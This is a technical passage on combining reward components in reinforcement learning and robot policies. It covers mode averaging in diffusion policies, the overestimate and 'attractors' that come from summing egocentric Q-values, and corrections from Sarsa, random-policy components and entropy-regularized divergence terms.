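The argument does not apply to choosing the action with the highest value, because that action can jump even when all the values change smoothly. If passing on the left has value 1 − y and passing on the right has value 1 + y, the better choice switches from left to right as y increases past 0. At y = 0 the two are equally good and either is safe. Zou and colleagues get the same effect from a network that outputs several Gaussians, each with a probability. The robot follows the center of the most probable Gaussian, and with this rule it avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried.

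Random sampling can also avoid the compromise action. The probability of passing on the right can rise smoothly from 0 to 1 as the car's position changes, without the car ever sampling a heading in the middle. A robot that samples at every step may still switch back and forth between sides. A robot that always takes the highest-valued action may do the same if sensor errors repeatedly move its estimated position across the switching point.

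### Diffusion and flow policies

Since 2023, many robot learning systems have used *diffusion policies*, which can represent several peaks without a fixed number of Gaussians. The policy starts from a random action, and a network trained on demonstrations moves it in small steps toward a plausible one. Each step follows the *score*, the slope of the logarithm of the probability. *Flow policies* are similar but learn a velocity that carries random noise to an action. If the demonstrations pass an obstacle on both sides, some starting noise should lead to the left and some to the right.

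These policies often use only one of two equally good options. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, tested this on Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. They started the block facing the wrong way, so that turning it clockwise and counterclockwise were equally good, and added a mirror image of every demonstration in each training batch. They trained ten policies and ran each 50 times. On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its preferred direction, and eight of the ten policies never used the other one. The preferred direction varied from policy to policy.

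Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to averaging during training. Once noise is added, a clockwise and a counterclockwise action can look alike, and the prediction with the least squared error is then their average. This is harmless if the network separates the two as the noise decreases. An exact calculation from the demonstrations does this and produces both directions about equally often. But the trained networks responded to the differences between the two directions only 5.6% as strongly as they should have, so a small accidental bias could send almost every run the same way.

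Their remedy pairs each demonstrated action with similar noise during training, so that different noise leads to different actions. This raised the share of the less common direction from 2.4% to 35%, and the policies did the task equally well. In other tasks, keeping more options had drawbacks. On a real humanoid robot that could use either arm, the new method used both equally, but success in putting fruit on a plate fell from 75% to 60%. In a simulated task with four options, the new method restored one that the ordinary policy never used, but that option succeeded only 40% of the time.

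The training data can also contain too few demonstrations to show every valid mode. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) describes a task with four valid modes. When the data had only one demonstration for each situation, the policy reproduced only the demonstrated mode, and increasing the number of random draws from 10 to 100 hardly helped recover the others.

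Having several peaks in the action distribution may matter less in common robot tasks than people assumed. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow policies with networks that output a single action, using the same architecture for both, on 28 benchmarks. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful, mostly tasks that need high precision. Pan and colleagues also had the robot carry out the average of the flow policy's actions over 64 random draws. Success on Push-T fell only from 0.97 to 0.95, and on a precise tool-hanging task from 0.80 to 0.76.

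This doesn't show that averaging two modes is safe. When Pan and colleagues sampled many actions from positions where going to either side would work, the flow policy's Push-T trajectories all went to one side, so their average was on that side too. Single-action networks may also do well because exact ties are rare, as they were in the driving tests. *MARS Policy* (2026) takes advantage of this by keeping several modes only at ambiguous decision points and predicting a single action elsewhere.

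### Combining diffusion policies

A robot can combine two trained diffusion policies by averaging their scores at every step of noise removal. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, do this with a weight w on one policy and 1 − w on the other. For two distributions p₁ and p₂,

$$w\,\nabla_a \log p_1(a) + (1-w)\,\nabla_a \log p_2(a) = \nabla_a \log\left[p_1(a)^{w}\,p_2(a)^{1-w}\right]$$

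so averaging scores amounts to multiplying probabilities. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CFG-Policy*, show that this is exact at any one noise level, but that the finished actions follow the product only approximately.

If both policies have a peak on each side of the obstacle, the combination usually keeps both peaks. Suppose one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.4, and the peaks are narrow and well separated. With equal weights, the combination goes left with probability of about 0.71 and otherwise goes right. But if one policy only goes left, the other only goes right, and both are equally wide Gaussians, their product has a single peak straight ahead. Combining two of the one-sided policies that Zhang and colleagues trained could have this result, because their preferred directions varied.

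Cao and colleagues combined pairs of policies trained for the same task, and most combinations outperformed both original policies. On four simulated tasks, two policies with average success rates of 78.8% and 59.9% reached 86.4% when combined. On a set of two-armed tasks, combinations beat the better original policy by up to 7 points. A real robot placed bottles correctly in 13 of 20 attempts with the combined policy, compared with 7 and 11 with the original policies. The researchers tried weights in steps of 0.1 and kept the best, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

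Their explanation is that both policies estimate the same correct score with different errors, and averaging cancels some of those errors. This does not apply to policies with different goals, which share no correct score. Even when the policies share a task, mixing in a weak one can lower the success rate. In a task of hitting a block with a hammer, one policy succeeded 76% of the time, the other never did, and the best mixture succeeded 61% of the time.

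Cao and colleagues also tried a rule that samples from either policy's distribution and another that favors actions on which the policies agree. On average, both did much better than score averaging, with a gain of more than 20 points for one pair of policies. Since the two rules had similar results, the improvement probably doesn't come from choosing one mode instead of blending them. On Push-T, one pair did worse under both rules than under score averaging.

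Ding and colleagues combine an exploring policy with one that pursues reward. In a simulated task with a four-legged robot, this raised the final score from −24 to 1,425. In those experiments, the combined policy only collected training data, and the final test used the reward-seeking policy alone. The result shows that a mixture can help an agent explore, but the experiments did not test whether the agent should act on the mixture afterwards.

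Combining policies also fails when the right response to two conditions together differs from the sum of the responses to each. In *Factored Diffusion Policies*, Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated racing drone on some combinations of track and gate size and tested it on others. They started from a score that ignores both conditions and added one correction for the track and one for the gate size. The drone passed 26 of 30 gates (87%) when one shared network supplied all the scores, but only 10% when each condition had a separate network. They then changed the demonstrations so that track and gate size affected each other. The shared network's success fell to 37% when it added the corrections, but did not fall when it took both conditions as input at once.

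Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, found that a planner can average between modes when it joins the segments of a single plan. Their planner builds a long route through a maze from short overlapping segments and averages the scores where they overlap. If one segment goes left around a wall and the next goes right, the scores nearly cancel and the route goes through the wall. With an earlier version of the method, only 15% to 60% of the plans for a giant maze stayed clear of the walls, depending on the task. Longer plans are more at risk because more segments have to agree. If each segment independently went to one of two sides with equal probability, four segments would all agree one time in eight.

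Lee and colleagues detect such plans by adding noise to them and having the network remove it. A plausible plan comes back nearly unchanged, but one that lies between two modes moves toward one of them. Steering the planner away from plans that change a lot, and from segments that are inconsistent with each other, raised the success rate from 69% to 100% for a simple point robot in a giant maze and from 67% to 89% for a four-legged robot. Penalizing inconsistency alone gave success rates of only 59% and 56%, since two segments can be consistent with each other and still go through the wall.

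## Why adding long-term values can stop an agent from committing

An agent that picks the action with the highest summed value avoids the problems of averaging commands. But when the values cover the long term, it can still fail to choose between its goals, and may put off the choice forever. This can happen even if every component has learned perfectly and all use the same units. The cause is the assumption about the agent's later actions built into each component's values.

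### The overestimate

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, component i's reward is r_i, and the agent arrives in state s′. Ordinary Q-learning then moves component i's estimate of Q_i(s,a) toward

$$r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

The maximum is over component i's own values, so the target assumes that the next action, and every action after it, will be the best one for component i. Component i therefore learns how much of its own reward the agent could collect if it pursued nothing else from then on. These are the egocentric values, and each is correct for an agent with only that component's goal.

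An agent with several goals has to take one action for all of them. For any action b in the next state, the definition of a maximum gives

$$Q_i(s',b) \le \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

Multiplying by the positive weights and adding over the components gives

$$\sum_i w_i Q_i(s',b) \le \sum_i w_i \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

This is true for every b, including the action with the highest sum, so

$$\max_{b} \sum_i w_i Q_i(s',b) \le \sum_i w_i \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

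The left side is the highest total for any single action. The right side is the egocentric components' contribution to the sum, where each component can use a different next action. The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every component. Otherwise, the sum is too high. The same error occurs with entropy-regularized components, which use a soft maximum instead of the ordinary one.

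The error can change the ranking of the actions because it is not the same for all of them. It tends to be largest for actions that keep several goals open. Once the agent has taken one goal and lost the others, the components no longer conflict, so their sum is not an overestimate. The sum is therefore biased toward postponing the choice.

### The stay-put example

Laroche and colleagues give a very small example. The agent can stay where it is, take goal 1 or take goal 2, and taking either goal ends the episode. If each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the egocentric values are:

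| | Stay | Take goal 1 | Take goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Component 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Most the agent can really earn | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Component 1 gives staying a value of 0.9 because it assumes the agent will take goal 1 on the next step. Component 2 also gives it 0.9 because it assumes the agent will take goal 2. Only one of these can happen, so staying is worth at most 0.9 in total. But the two values add up to 1.8, which is more than 1, so the agent stays. On the next step it faces the same values and stays again, so it never reaches a goal and earns nothing.

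For goals worth r₁ and r₂, staying has a total of γ(r₁ + r₂), and the agent stays whenever

$$\gamma > \frac{\max(r_1, r_2)}{r_1+r_2}$$

With rewards of 3 and 1, the threshold is a discount of 0.75. At 0.9, the agent stays, because 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 is more than 3. At 0.7, staying is worth only 2.8, so the agent takes the larger reward. More goals make the problem worse, because with n equal goals the threshold is 1/n. An agent with ten equal goals stays at any discount above 0.1.

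Laroche and colleagues compare this with Buridan's ass, an old philosophical puzzle in which an equally hungry and thirsty donkey dies because it cannot choose between food and water. Tossing a coin would break the donkey's tie, but it would not help this agent, because staying has a strictly higher total than moving toward either goal, even when one goal is worth three times as much as the other. If the agent took a random action 10% of the time, it would reach a goal only by accident, after 15 steps on average.

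Staying is undominated at each step according to the values in the table, because neither goal is at least as good for both components. But staying forever gives both components 0. Taking goal 1 would be better for component 1 and no worse for component 2, and tossing a coin between the goals would give each component 0.5 on average. A weighted sum is guaranteed never to pick an action that is dominated according to the values in the table, but here the values for staying are based on two futures that cannot both happen.

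*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues) describes a trained agent that did much the same thing. The grid contained cliffs, a monster, gold worth 10 and a treasure worth 15, and reaching the treasure ended the episode. When the agent summed egocentric values, it walked to the square directly below the treasure, then kept moving right, into a wall, until the episode ended. The component for gold gave extra value to every move except the one that took the treasure, because after any other move the agent could still go and get the gold. With the paper's discount of 0.99, waiting one step reduces the treasure's value only from 15 to 14.85, so any value above 0.15 for the gold is enough to keep the agent waiting.

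Juozapaitis and colleagues also trained such an agent on the simulated lunar lander. It got worse as training went on, and eventually chose to do nothing and crash rather than fire an engine. Egocentric values could produce this behavior. The fuel component is calculated as if the engines will stay off from the next step on, while the landing component is calculated as if they will fire as needed. Doing nothing now therefore appears to lead to a safe landing with no fuel penalty, and the same is true one step later. But the experiment does not isolate this cause. Juozapaitis and colleagues also found large positive values for components that could only receive penalties, and they traced these to the optimization method used to train the network.

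### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues call a state s an *attractor* if

$$\max_{a}\sum_i w_i Q_i(s,a) < \gamma \sum_i w_i \max_{a} Q_i(s,a)$$

The left side is the components' total value for the best available action, and the right side is their total value for staying in s for one more step. In the stay-put example, the left side is 1, excluding the option of staying, and the right side is 1.8. Laroche and colleagues prove that a state is an attractor exactly when an agent that sums egocentric values would stay there if it could.

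The agent can get stuck by standing still or by wandering among several attractors without ever reaching a goal. If no action keeps it in an attractor or leads to another one, it leaves, and the attractor has no lasting effect.

Attractors can arise even when the agent could reach all its goals. In another example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent in a grid has a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away to the north, east and west. Each fruit is worth 1, and eating one does not end the episode. With a discount of 0.9, a fruit is worth 0.9 to its component if the agent will eat it on its second move, 0.81 on the third and 0.729 on the fourth. If the agent bumps into the wall, it wastes one move, and each component assumes that the agent will then head straight for its fruit. The totals are

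$$\text{wall: } 3 \times 0.81 = 2.43, \qquad \text{north: } 0.9 + 2 \times 0.729 = 2.358$$

Going north instead of wasting a move adds 0.09 to one component but takes 0.081 from each of the other two, which lowers the total by 0.072. East and west have the same total as north, so the agent bumps into the wall forever. With three fruits, this happens at any discount between 0.5 and 1. With only two fruits, on opposite sides, the gain of 0.09 would exceed the single loss of 0.081, and the agent would move toward one of them.

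In an open grid, the agent could eat the three fruits on its second, sixth and tenth moves, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.59 + 0.39 = 1.88. No policy can earn the 2.43 calculated for hitting the wall, because the agent would have to set off in three directions at once.

Laroche and colleagues prove that two conditions rule out attractors. One is that no component rates any action as worse than wasting a turn:

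$$Q_i(s,a) \ge \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s,a')$$

Adding this up over the components shows that no state can be an attractor. The paper's example is scheduling, where each component tracks one job, and time spent on another job only delays it. Navigation does not meet the condition, because a step in the wrong direction uses up two turns, one to take it and one to undo it. The stay-put example doesn't meet it either, because taking goal 2 loses goal 1 for good.

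The other condition is a low discount factor. Suppose that the agent can undo any move with its next one and that no reward is negative. Group the components by which action each ranks first, and let V be the largest total that any group gives to its own first choice. Let W be the total for all the other groups' first choices. If the agent takes the action behind V, the other components lose at most two turns, so it gets at least V + γ²W. Staying would get γ(V + W). Moving is at least as good when

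$$V + \gamma^2 W \ge \gamma(V+W), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad V \ge \gamma W$$

No other group has a total above V, so with |A| actions, W is at most (|A| − 1)V. A discount of 1/(|A| − 1) or less is therefore low enough. With four actions, the limit is 1/3. If one of the four only keeps the agent in place, like bumping into the wall, only three directions compete and the limit rises to 1/2, which matches the three-fruit example.

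An agent with no attractors keeps making progress toward its goals, but its policy may still be suboptimal. A low discount factor also changes the task, because distant rewards count for almost nothing.

### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues looked for attractors in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves around a maze with 76 positions, and each position except the starting one has a 50% chance of containing a fruit. The player gains 1 point for eating a fruit and loses 10 for touching either of two randomly moving ghosts. The game ends when the player has eaten all the fruit or has made 300 moves.

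The divided agent has one component for every possible fruit and one for each ghost. A fruit component stores values for each of the player's 76 positions, and a ghost component stores values for every combination of the player's position and the ghost's. An average game has 37.5 fruits, so about 40 components are active at the start. The agent adds their values without weights.

The researchers compared six methods. Two used a single learner for the whole game, and the other four used components that differed in their discount or in their assumptions about later actions. Each method trained for a million moves, with 80 test games after every 20,000 moves.

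| Method | Discount | Behavior after training |
|---|---|---|
| Single learner with a linear value function | | Slightly worse than egocentric components at 0.9 |
| Single learner with a deep network | | Far from optimal, and sometimes touches a ghost |
| Components that assume their own control (egocentric) | 0.9 | Goes to the center of the maze and stops |
| Components that assume their own control (egocentric) | 0.4 | Close to optimal |
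| Components that assume random actions | 0.9 | Better than the deep network, but rarely eats all the fruit |
| Components that predict the agent's own choices | 0.9 | Close to optimal |

At a discount of 0.9, the egocentric agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. It avoided the ghost perfectly but ignored the fruit. At 0.4, the agent headed for nearby fruit and passed close to the ghosts without touching them. Ignoring distant fruit did little harm, because always heading for the closest fruit works nearly as well in this maze as following the shortest route through all of it, which is very hard to find. The agent finished games about 20 moves sooner than one whose components predicted its choices.

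A discount of 0.4 is below the limit of 1/2 for four moves, although the theorem does not strictly cover Pac-Boy because touching a ghost has a negative reward. The agents with discounts of 0.9 and 0.4 were otherwise the same, so the difference in their behavior is good evidence that attractors caused the standstill.

The low discount worked less well when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to every component's reward on every move. The components that predicted the agent's choices at 0.9 then scored higher than the egocentric components at 0.4, even when their noise had 100 times the variance. A fruit six steps away has a discounted value of 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01 at the lower discount and 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 at the higher one. Noise easily hides a value of 0.01, so the agent with the low discount could reliably detect only the closest fruit. A low discount would probably also work less well in a task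 where the important rewards are far away.

Egocentric values are easy to learn. Laroche and colleagues trained networks on the exact values of 1,000 states of a game with five fruits in a small grid. The best policy plans a route through all five, so its value depends on the order in which the agent visits them. The sum of egocentric values depends only on the distance to each fruit. Agents that used the exact egocentric values performed worse than agents that used the exact optimal values, but when both relied on trained networks, the egocentric agents did better. The egocentric agents' performance fell sharply as the discount approached 1.

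### Components that evaluate the agent's real policy

The Sarsa rule that Russell and Zimdars use removes the overestimate, because it replaces the maximum in the target with the value of the action a′ that the agent really takes:

$$r_i + \gamma Q_i(s',a')$$

In the stay-put example, suppose that both components start with egocentric values and that each update replaces the old estimate completely. Each time the agent stays, each component's value for staying is multiplied by 0.9, so the total falls from 1.8 to 1.62, then 1.46, and so on. After six steps it is 0.96, less than the value of either goal, and the agent takes one of them. If it settles on goal 1, another visit to the choice would change the value of staying to 0.9 for component 1 and 0 for component 2, giving a correct total of 0.9.

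Laroche and colleagues prove that components of this kind lead to an optimal policy if each one has access to the full state. Let Q_Σ be the weighted sum of the components, and let a* be the action with the highest sum in the next state. Each component satisfies

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_i + \gamma Q_i(s',a^*)\right]$$

Multiplying by the weights and adding gives

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma Q_\Sigma(s',a^*)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\Sigma(s',a')\right]$$

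where r is the combined reward. The second equality holds because a* is by definition the action that maximizes the sum. The result is the Bellman optimality equation, and the optimal Q-function is its only solution, so Q_Σ must be optimal. With egocentric components, the last step would have a sum of separate maxima in place of the single maximum, and the equation would not hold.

The proof describes the values the components should end up with. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that learning reaches them when the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. Their rule, *decomposed reward Q-learning*, finds the action with the highest sum in the next state and uses that action in every component's update. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, which may be a random one taken to explore, so its values include the reward lost to exploring. Agents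 trained with either rule found the best route to the treasure in the cliff world and learned to land the lunar lander safely. Egocentric components had failed at both tasks. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid the overestimate similarly by building on actor-critic methods, in which the value functions evaluate the agent's current policy.

In *Eye Movements for Reward Maximization*, Sprague and Ballard add up values learned by Sarsa to choose what they call a compromise action. Their simulated pedestrian has three components, for staying on the sidewalk, avoiding obstacles and picking up litter. Every 0.3 seconds it turns 15 degrees left, turns 15 degrees right or goes straight. It gets 1 point for each time step on the sidewalk, 4 for each step without a collision and 2 for each piece of litter. When all three components received up-to-date information, it averaged 5.04 points per step, compared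 with 4.06 for random actions. Staying on the sidewalk without collisions earns 5, so the pedestrian seems to have done both nearly all the time. This shows that a sum can work well in this task, but not how much the learning rule mattered, because the study did not compare Sarsa with egocentric learning.

Rothkopf and Ballard (2010) explain in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior* that Sarsa suits components because the agent will not always follow any one component's recommendation. They also consider an agent that receives only one total reward and must work out how much of it each component earned. In their method, each component estimates its own share using the other components' estimates of theirs.

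Using Sarsa does not help if each component trains alone. Zhang, Song and Ballard (2015), in *Global Policy Construction in Modular Reinforcement Learning*, trained separate components for collecting a prize, avoiding an obstacle and escaping a predator, then combined the stored values in a grid with many such objects. Each component had sole control during its training, so Sarsa evaluated that component's own policy. The resulting values were therefore close to egocentric, and adding them brings back the overestimate. The discount for prizes was 0.7, high enough to trap an agent in the three-fruit example. The combined agents still collected all the prizes more often than an agent that looked only one step ahead. A run counted as a failure if the predator caught the agent or the run lasted more than 250 steps, so the success rates do not measure how often an agent got stuck.

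The need for full state information is a serious limitation, because components are often used mainly so that each can ignore most of the state. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf in a small grid. Its food component ignores the wolf, and its wolf component ignores the food.

A component that receives only part of the state cannot always predict what the agent will do. At a given position, for example, the rabbit may approach the food when the wolf is far away and run from the food when the wolf is near. The food component's input is the same in both situations, so it learns an average of the two values, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. Laroche and colleagues have no proof that such components converge, but they never saw learning fail to settle. In Pac-Boy, where each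 component received only a small part of the state, the agent was close to optimal after 10 of the 50 rounds of training. It had trouble eating the last few fruits, possibly because the fruit components had learned mostly from games in which the agent often left one fruit to go after others.

Learning from the agent's real behavior does not correct badly chosen reward units. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf component's rewards by ten, the rabbit learned a worse policy by their fixed measure, which gave 1 point for a step with food, 0.5 for any other safe step and 0 for meeting the wolf. The optimality proof still holds, because the larger rewards define a different task, in which the wolf matters ten times as much. It shows that the learned policy is best for the combined reward, whether or not that reward matches what the designer wants.

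### Components that evaluate a random policy

Components can also agree about the future by all assuming that the agent will act at random. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, replace the maximum in the target with the average over all actions:

$$r_i + \gamma \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

All the components now evaluate the same policy, so their values add up exactly. Each component can also ignore the parts of the state that don't affect its own reward, since it no longer has to predict what the others will make the agent do.

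In the stay-put example, a random agent takes each of the three actions with probability 1/3. If v is the value of the state to component 1, then v = (1 + 0 + 0.9v)/3, so v is about 0.48. Staying is worth 0.9v, or about 0.43, to each component. The total for staying is therefore about 0.86, which is less than the total of 1 for a goal, so the agent chooses a goal. The total for staying is below 1 at any discount below 1, so this remedy works without making the agent short-sighted.

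The agent takes the action with the highest total rather than a random one. This is at least as good as behaving randomly but may be far from optimal. van Seijen and colleagues found that it often works well for navigation, because a random walker is more likely to come across an object when it starts nearby. The values therefore rise toward the object, and an agent that follows them goes there.

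In a game where the agent collects five fruits from a 10 × 10 grid, components that assumed random actions did better than egocentric ones, even though the researchers tuned the discount separately for each. Both used the same network. A single learner with that network took longer to collect the fruit than the best version with components.

van Seijen and colleagues then applied the method to Ms. Pac-Man, with a component for every pellet, fruit and ghost. These are the final scores, starting either from the normal beginning of the game or from random points in a human player's game:

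| Player | Normal start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of random-policy components | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier learning method | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Single learner given the same object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

The components trained on about 150 million frames, and the single learner in the last row trained on 800 million. Giving the single learner each object's location barely improved its score, so the large difference must come from how the agent learned its values. The designers also helped the components by specifying that each object's value depends only on how easily Ms. Pac-Man can reach its location. The results do not separate this help from the effect of assuming random actions. In another experiment, the agent reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display, but it did so by replaying sequences of moves that had worked before.

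The main weakness of assuming random actions is that it greatly exaggerates danger. Suppose an agent stands on a riverbank, across a bridge one square long from a goal worth 1. On the bridge, one of its four moves reaches the goal, one goes back, and the other two lead to falls worth −10. On the bank, three of the four moves leave it where it is. A competent agent would cross in two moves and earn 0.9, but a random walker on the bridge has a 50% chance of falling on its next move. With a discount of 0.9, the random-policy value of stepping onto the bridge is about −5.1, and the value of waiting on the bank is about −3.5. The agent therefore waits forever, even though it has no attractor in the sense of Laroche and colleagues.

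An early version of the Ms. Pac-Man agent had a similar problem. It gave each pellet a weight of 10 and each ghost a weight of −1,000. Scores climbed to about 10,000, then started to fall. When there were many pellets on the board, their combined values were large enough to draw the agent through the maze, but when only a few were left, the ghosts' values dominated the sum. The agent kept away from the ghosts and failed to finish the level. More training made this worse because the agent learned more of the ways a random walker could run into a ghost.

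van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by adding up the values for everything that earns points, rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1, and reducing the ghosts' weight to −10. The last pellet on the board then has as much influence as a full board had before. Rescaling can hide how much is at stake, as it does for the vacuum cleaner, but here the designers wanted the agent to pursue a single remaining pellet as strongly as a hundred. With this change, the scores no longer fell as training continued.

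## What entropy regularization does and does not repair

Component values add up exactly when every component assumes random actions, but their total can be far too high when the components are egocentric. *Entropy-regularized* reinforcement learning lies between these cases. It gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, so each component's values assume that the agent will usually, but not always, do what is best for that component. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues argued in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) that this makes values safer to add. Entropy regularization often makes the totals more accurate, but it does not reliably change which action has the highest total.

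### Soft Q-functions

The *entropy* of a policy π in state s measures how random its choice is:

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$$

It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and reaches its maximum of log n if the agent picks each of n actions equally often. An entropy-regularized agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t)+\tau H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\right]$$

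where the temperature τ is the weight on entropy. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

A *soft Q-function* counts the later entropy bonuses along with the rewards. The optimal one satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s)=\tau\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$$

where s′ is the next state and V(s) is the soft maximum of the action values. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, their soft maximum is 1.00 at a temperature of 0.1 and 1.31 at a temperature of 1. In the second case the best policy takes the better action 73% of the time, which brings an average reward of 0.73 and an entropy bonus of 0.58.

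The best policy follows the Boltzmann rule:

$$\pi(a|s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\tau}\ \propto\ e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$$

If passing an obstacle on the left and on the right are equally good, this policy chooses each side equally often, whereas an ordinary agent would settle on one arbitrarily.

### Averaging soft values multiplies the policies

Haarnoja and colleagues train one component for each reward, then average the soft Q-functions to act on the average reward. Averaging matters because each soft Q-function already contains the entropy bonuses, and a plain sum of two would count them twice. Rearranging the Boltzmann rule gives

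$$Q_i(s,a)=V_i(s)+\tau\log\pi_i(a|s)$$

Since V_i(s) is the same for every action, it has no effect on the choice. With weights b and 1 − b, the combined policy is therefore

$$\pi(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_1(a|s)^{b}\,\pi_2(a|s)^{1-b}$$

This favors actions that have a substantial probability under both components. Suppose one component gives three actions the probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the other gives them the same probabilities in reverse order. With equal weights, the combined policy takes the middle action 72% of the time, because each of the other two has a probability of only 0.01 under one component.

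That is the right result if the middle action serves both goals, but at an obstacle it may cause a crash.

### A bound on the overestimate

Soft values are still egocentric, so the overestimate remains. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the average Q_Σ = ½(Q₁ + Q₂) is never too low, and they limit how much too high it can be:

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^*(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_\Sigma(s,a)-C(s,a)$$

Q* is the optimal soft Q-function for the average reward. The allowance C is the solution of

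$$C(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D_{1/2}\big(\pi_1(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|s')\big)+\max_{a'}C(s',a')\Big]$$

The theorem assumes a temperature of 1. The expectation is over the next state s′, π₁ and π₂ are the components' own optimal policies, and D_{1/2} is the Rényi divergence of order ½:

$$D_{1/2}(p\,\|\,q)=-2\log\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical policies and infinite for policies with no actions in common. If there are two actions and each policy takes a different one 90% of the time, the divergence is about 1.02. The equation for C looks like an ordinary Q-learning equation with the divergence in place of the reward, so C is the total disagreement an agent would encounter if it sought out the states where the components disagree most.

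An accurate value function is useful only if it leads to good actions, so a second theorem limits what the agent loses by following the averaged values:

$$Q^{\pi_\Sigma}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^*(s,a)-L(s,a)$$

$$L(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\Sigma}\big[C(s',a')+L(s',a')\big]$$

Here π_Σ is the policy the agent gets from Q_Σ. The left side of the inequality is that policy's soft value for the average reward, and L is the total of the allowances C along the path the agent takes.

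Haarnoja and colleagues say that the bound is probably quite loose, and it is loose in this simple case. Suppose the divergence is 1 in every state and the discount is 0.9. Then C is 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 for every action, and L is 81. Because the components disagree equally in every state, the overestimate is the same for all actions, so it cannot change the agent's policy and the real loss is 0.

### The exact correction

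Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, replaced the bound with an equation. They start from the weighted average of the soft values and repeatedly apply the soft Q-learning update for the combined reward R_b = bR₁ + (1 − b)R₂. These updates converge to the optimal values from any starting point. Let C_k be the amount by which the estimate has dropped below the average after k updates, so C₀ = 0. The next update gives

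$$Q_{k+1}=R_b+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\tau\log\sum_{a'}e^{(bQ_1+(1-b)Q_2-C_k)/\tau}\right]$$

where the terms inside the sum refer to s′ and a′. Replacing each Q_i with V_i + τ log π_i lets the state values come out of the logarithm:

$$Q_{k+1}=R_b+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[bV_1+(1-b)V_2\big]+\gamma\tau\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sum_{a'}\pi_1^{b}\,\pi_2^{1-b}\,e^{-C_k/\tau}\right]$$

Each component satisfies Q_i = R_i + γE[V_i], so everything before the last term equals bQ₁ + (1 − b)Q₂. The last term must then be the new correction with its sign reversed:

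$$C_{k+1}(s,a)=-\gamma\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log\sum_{a'}\pi_1(a'|s')^{b}\,\pi_2(a'|s')^{1-b}\,e^{-C_k(s',a')/\tau}\right]$$

As k grows, C_k approaches a limit C, and

$$Q_b^*(s,a)=bQ_1(s,a)+(1-b)Q_2(s,a)-C(s,a)$$

Haarnoja and colleagues use nearly the same steps in their proof, but they replace C_k(s′,a′) with its largest value over all actions, which turns the equation into an inequality.

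The two papers agree, although their stated results differ by a factor of two. With equal weights, the first correction in Hunt and colleagues' derivation is γτ times half the expected divergence D_{1/2}. The proof in Haarnoja and colleagues' appendix also gives half, but their theorem contains the whole divergence. The theorem is still true, but it allows twice as much overestimation as its proof does.

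A choice between two rooms shows how the correction can reverse a decision. In the first room, one door is worth 1 to the first component and 0 to the second, and the other door is the reverse. In the second room, one door is worth 0.75 to both components and the other is worth nothing to either. At a temperature of 0.1:

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the components' soft values | 1.00 | 0.75 |
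| Correction | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Correct soft value | 0.57 | 0.75 |

An agent that averages the values enters the first room, where it can satisfy only one component. The corrected agent enters the second.

Hunt and colleagues tested a similar choice with a simulated point that moves around a plane. Two neighboring areas were each worth 1 to a different component, and a third area, in another direction, was worth 0.75 to both. Both components' policies moved the point down and to the left, toward the neighboring areas, so the averaged values also favored that direction. The correction was large for that direction because the policies would diverge once the point arrived, so the corrected agent went to the shared area instead. The researchers got the same result with a simulated arm.

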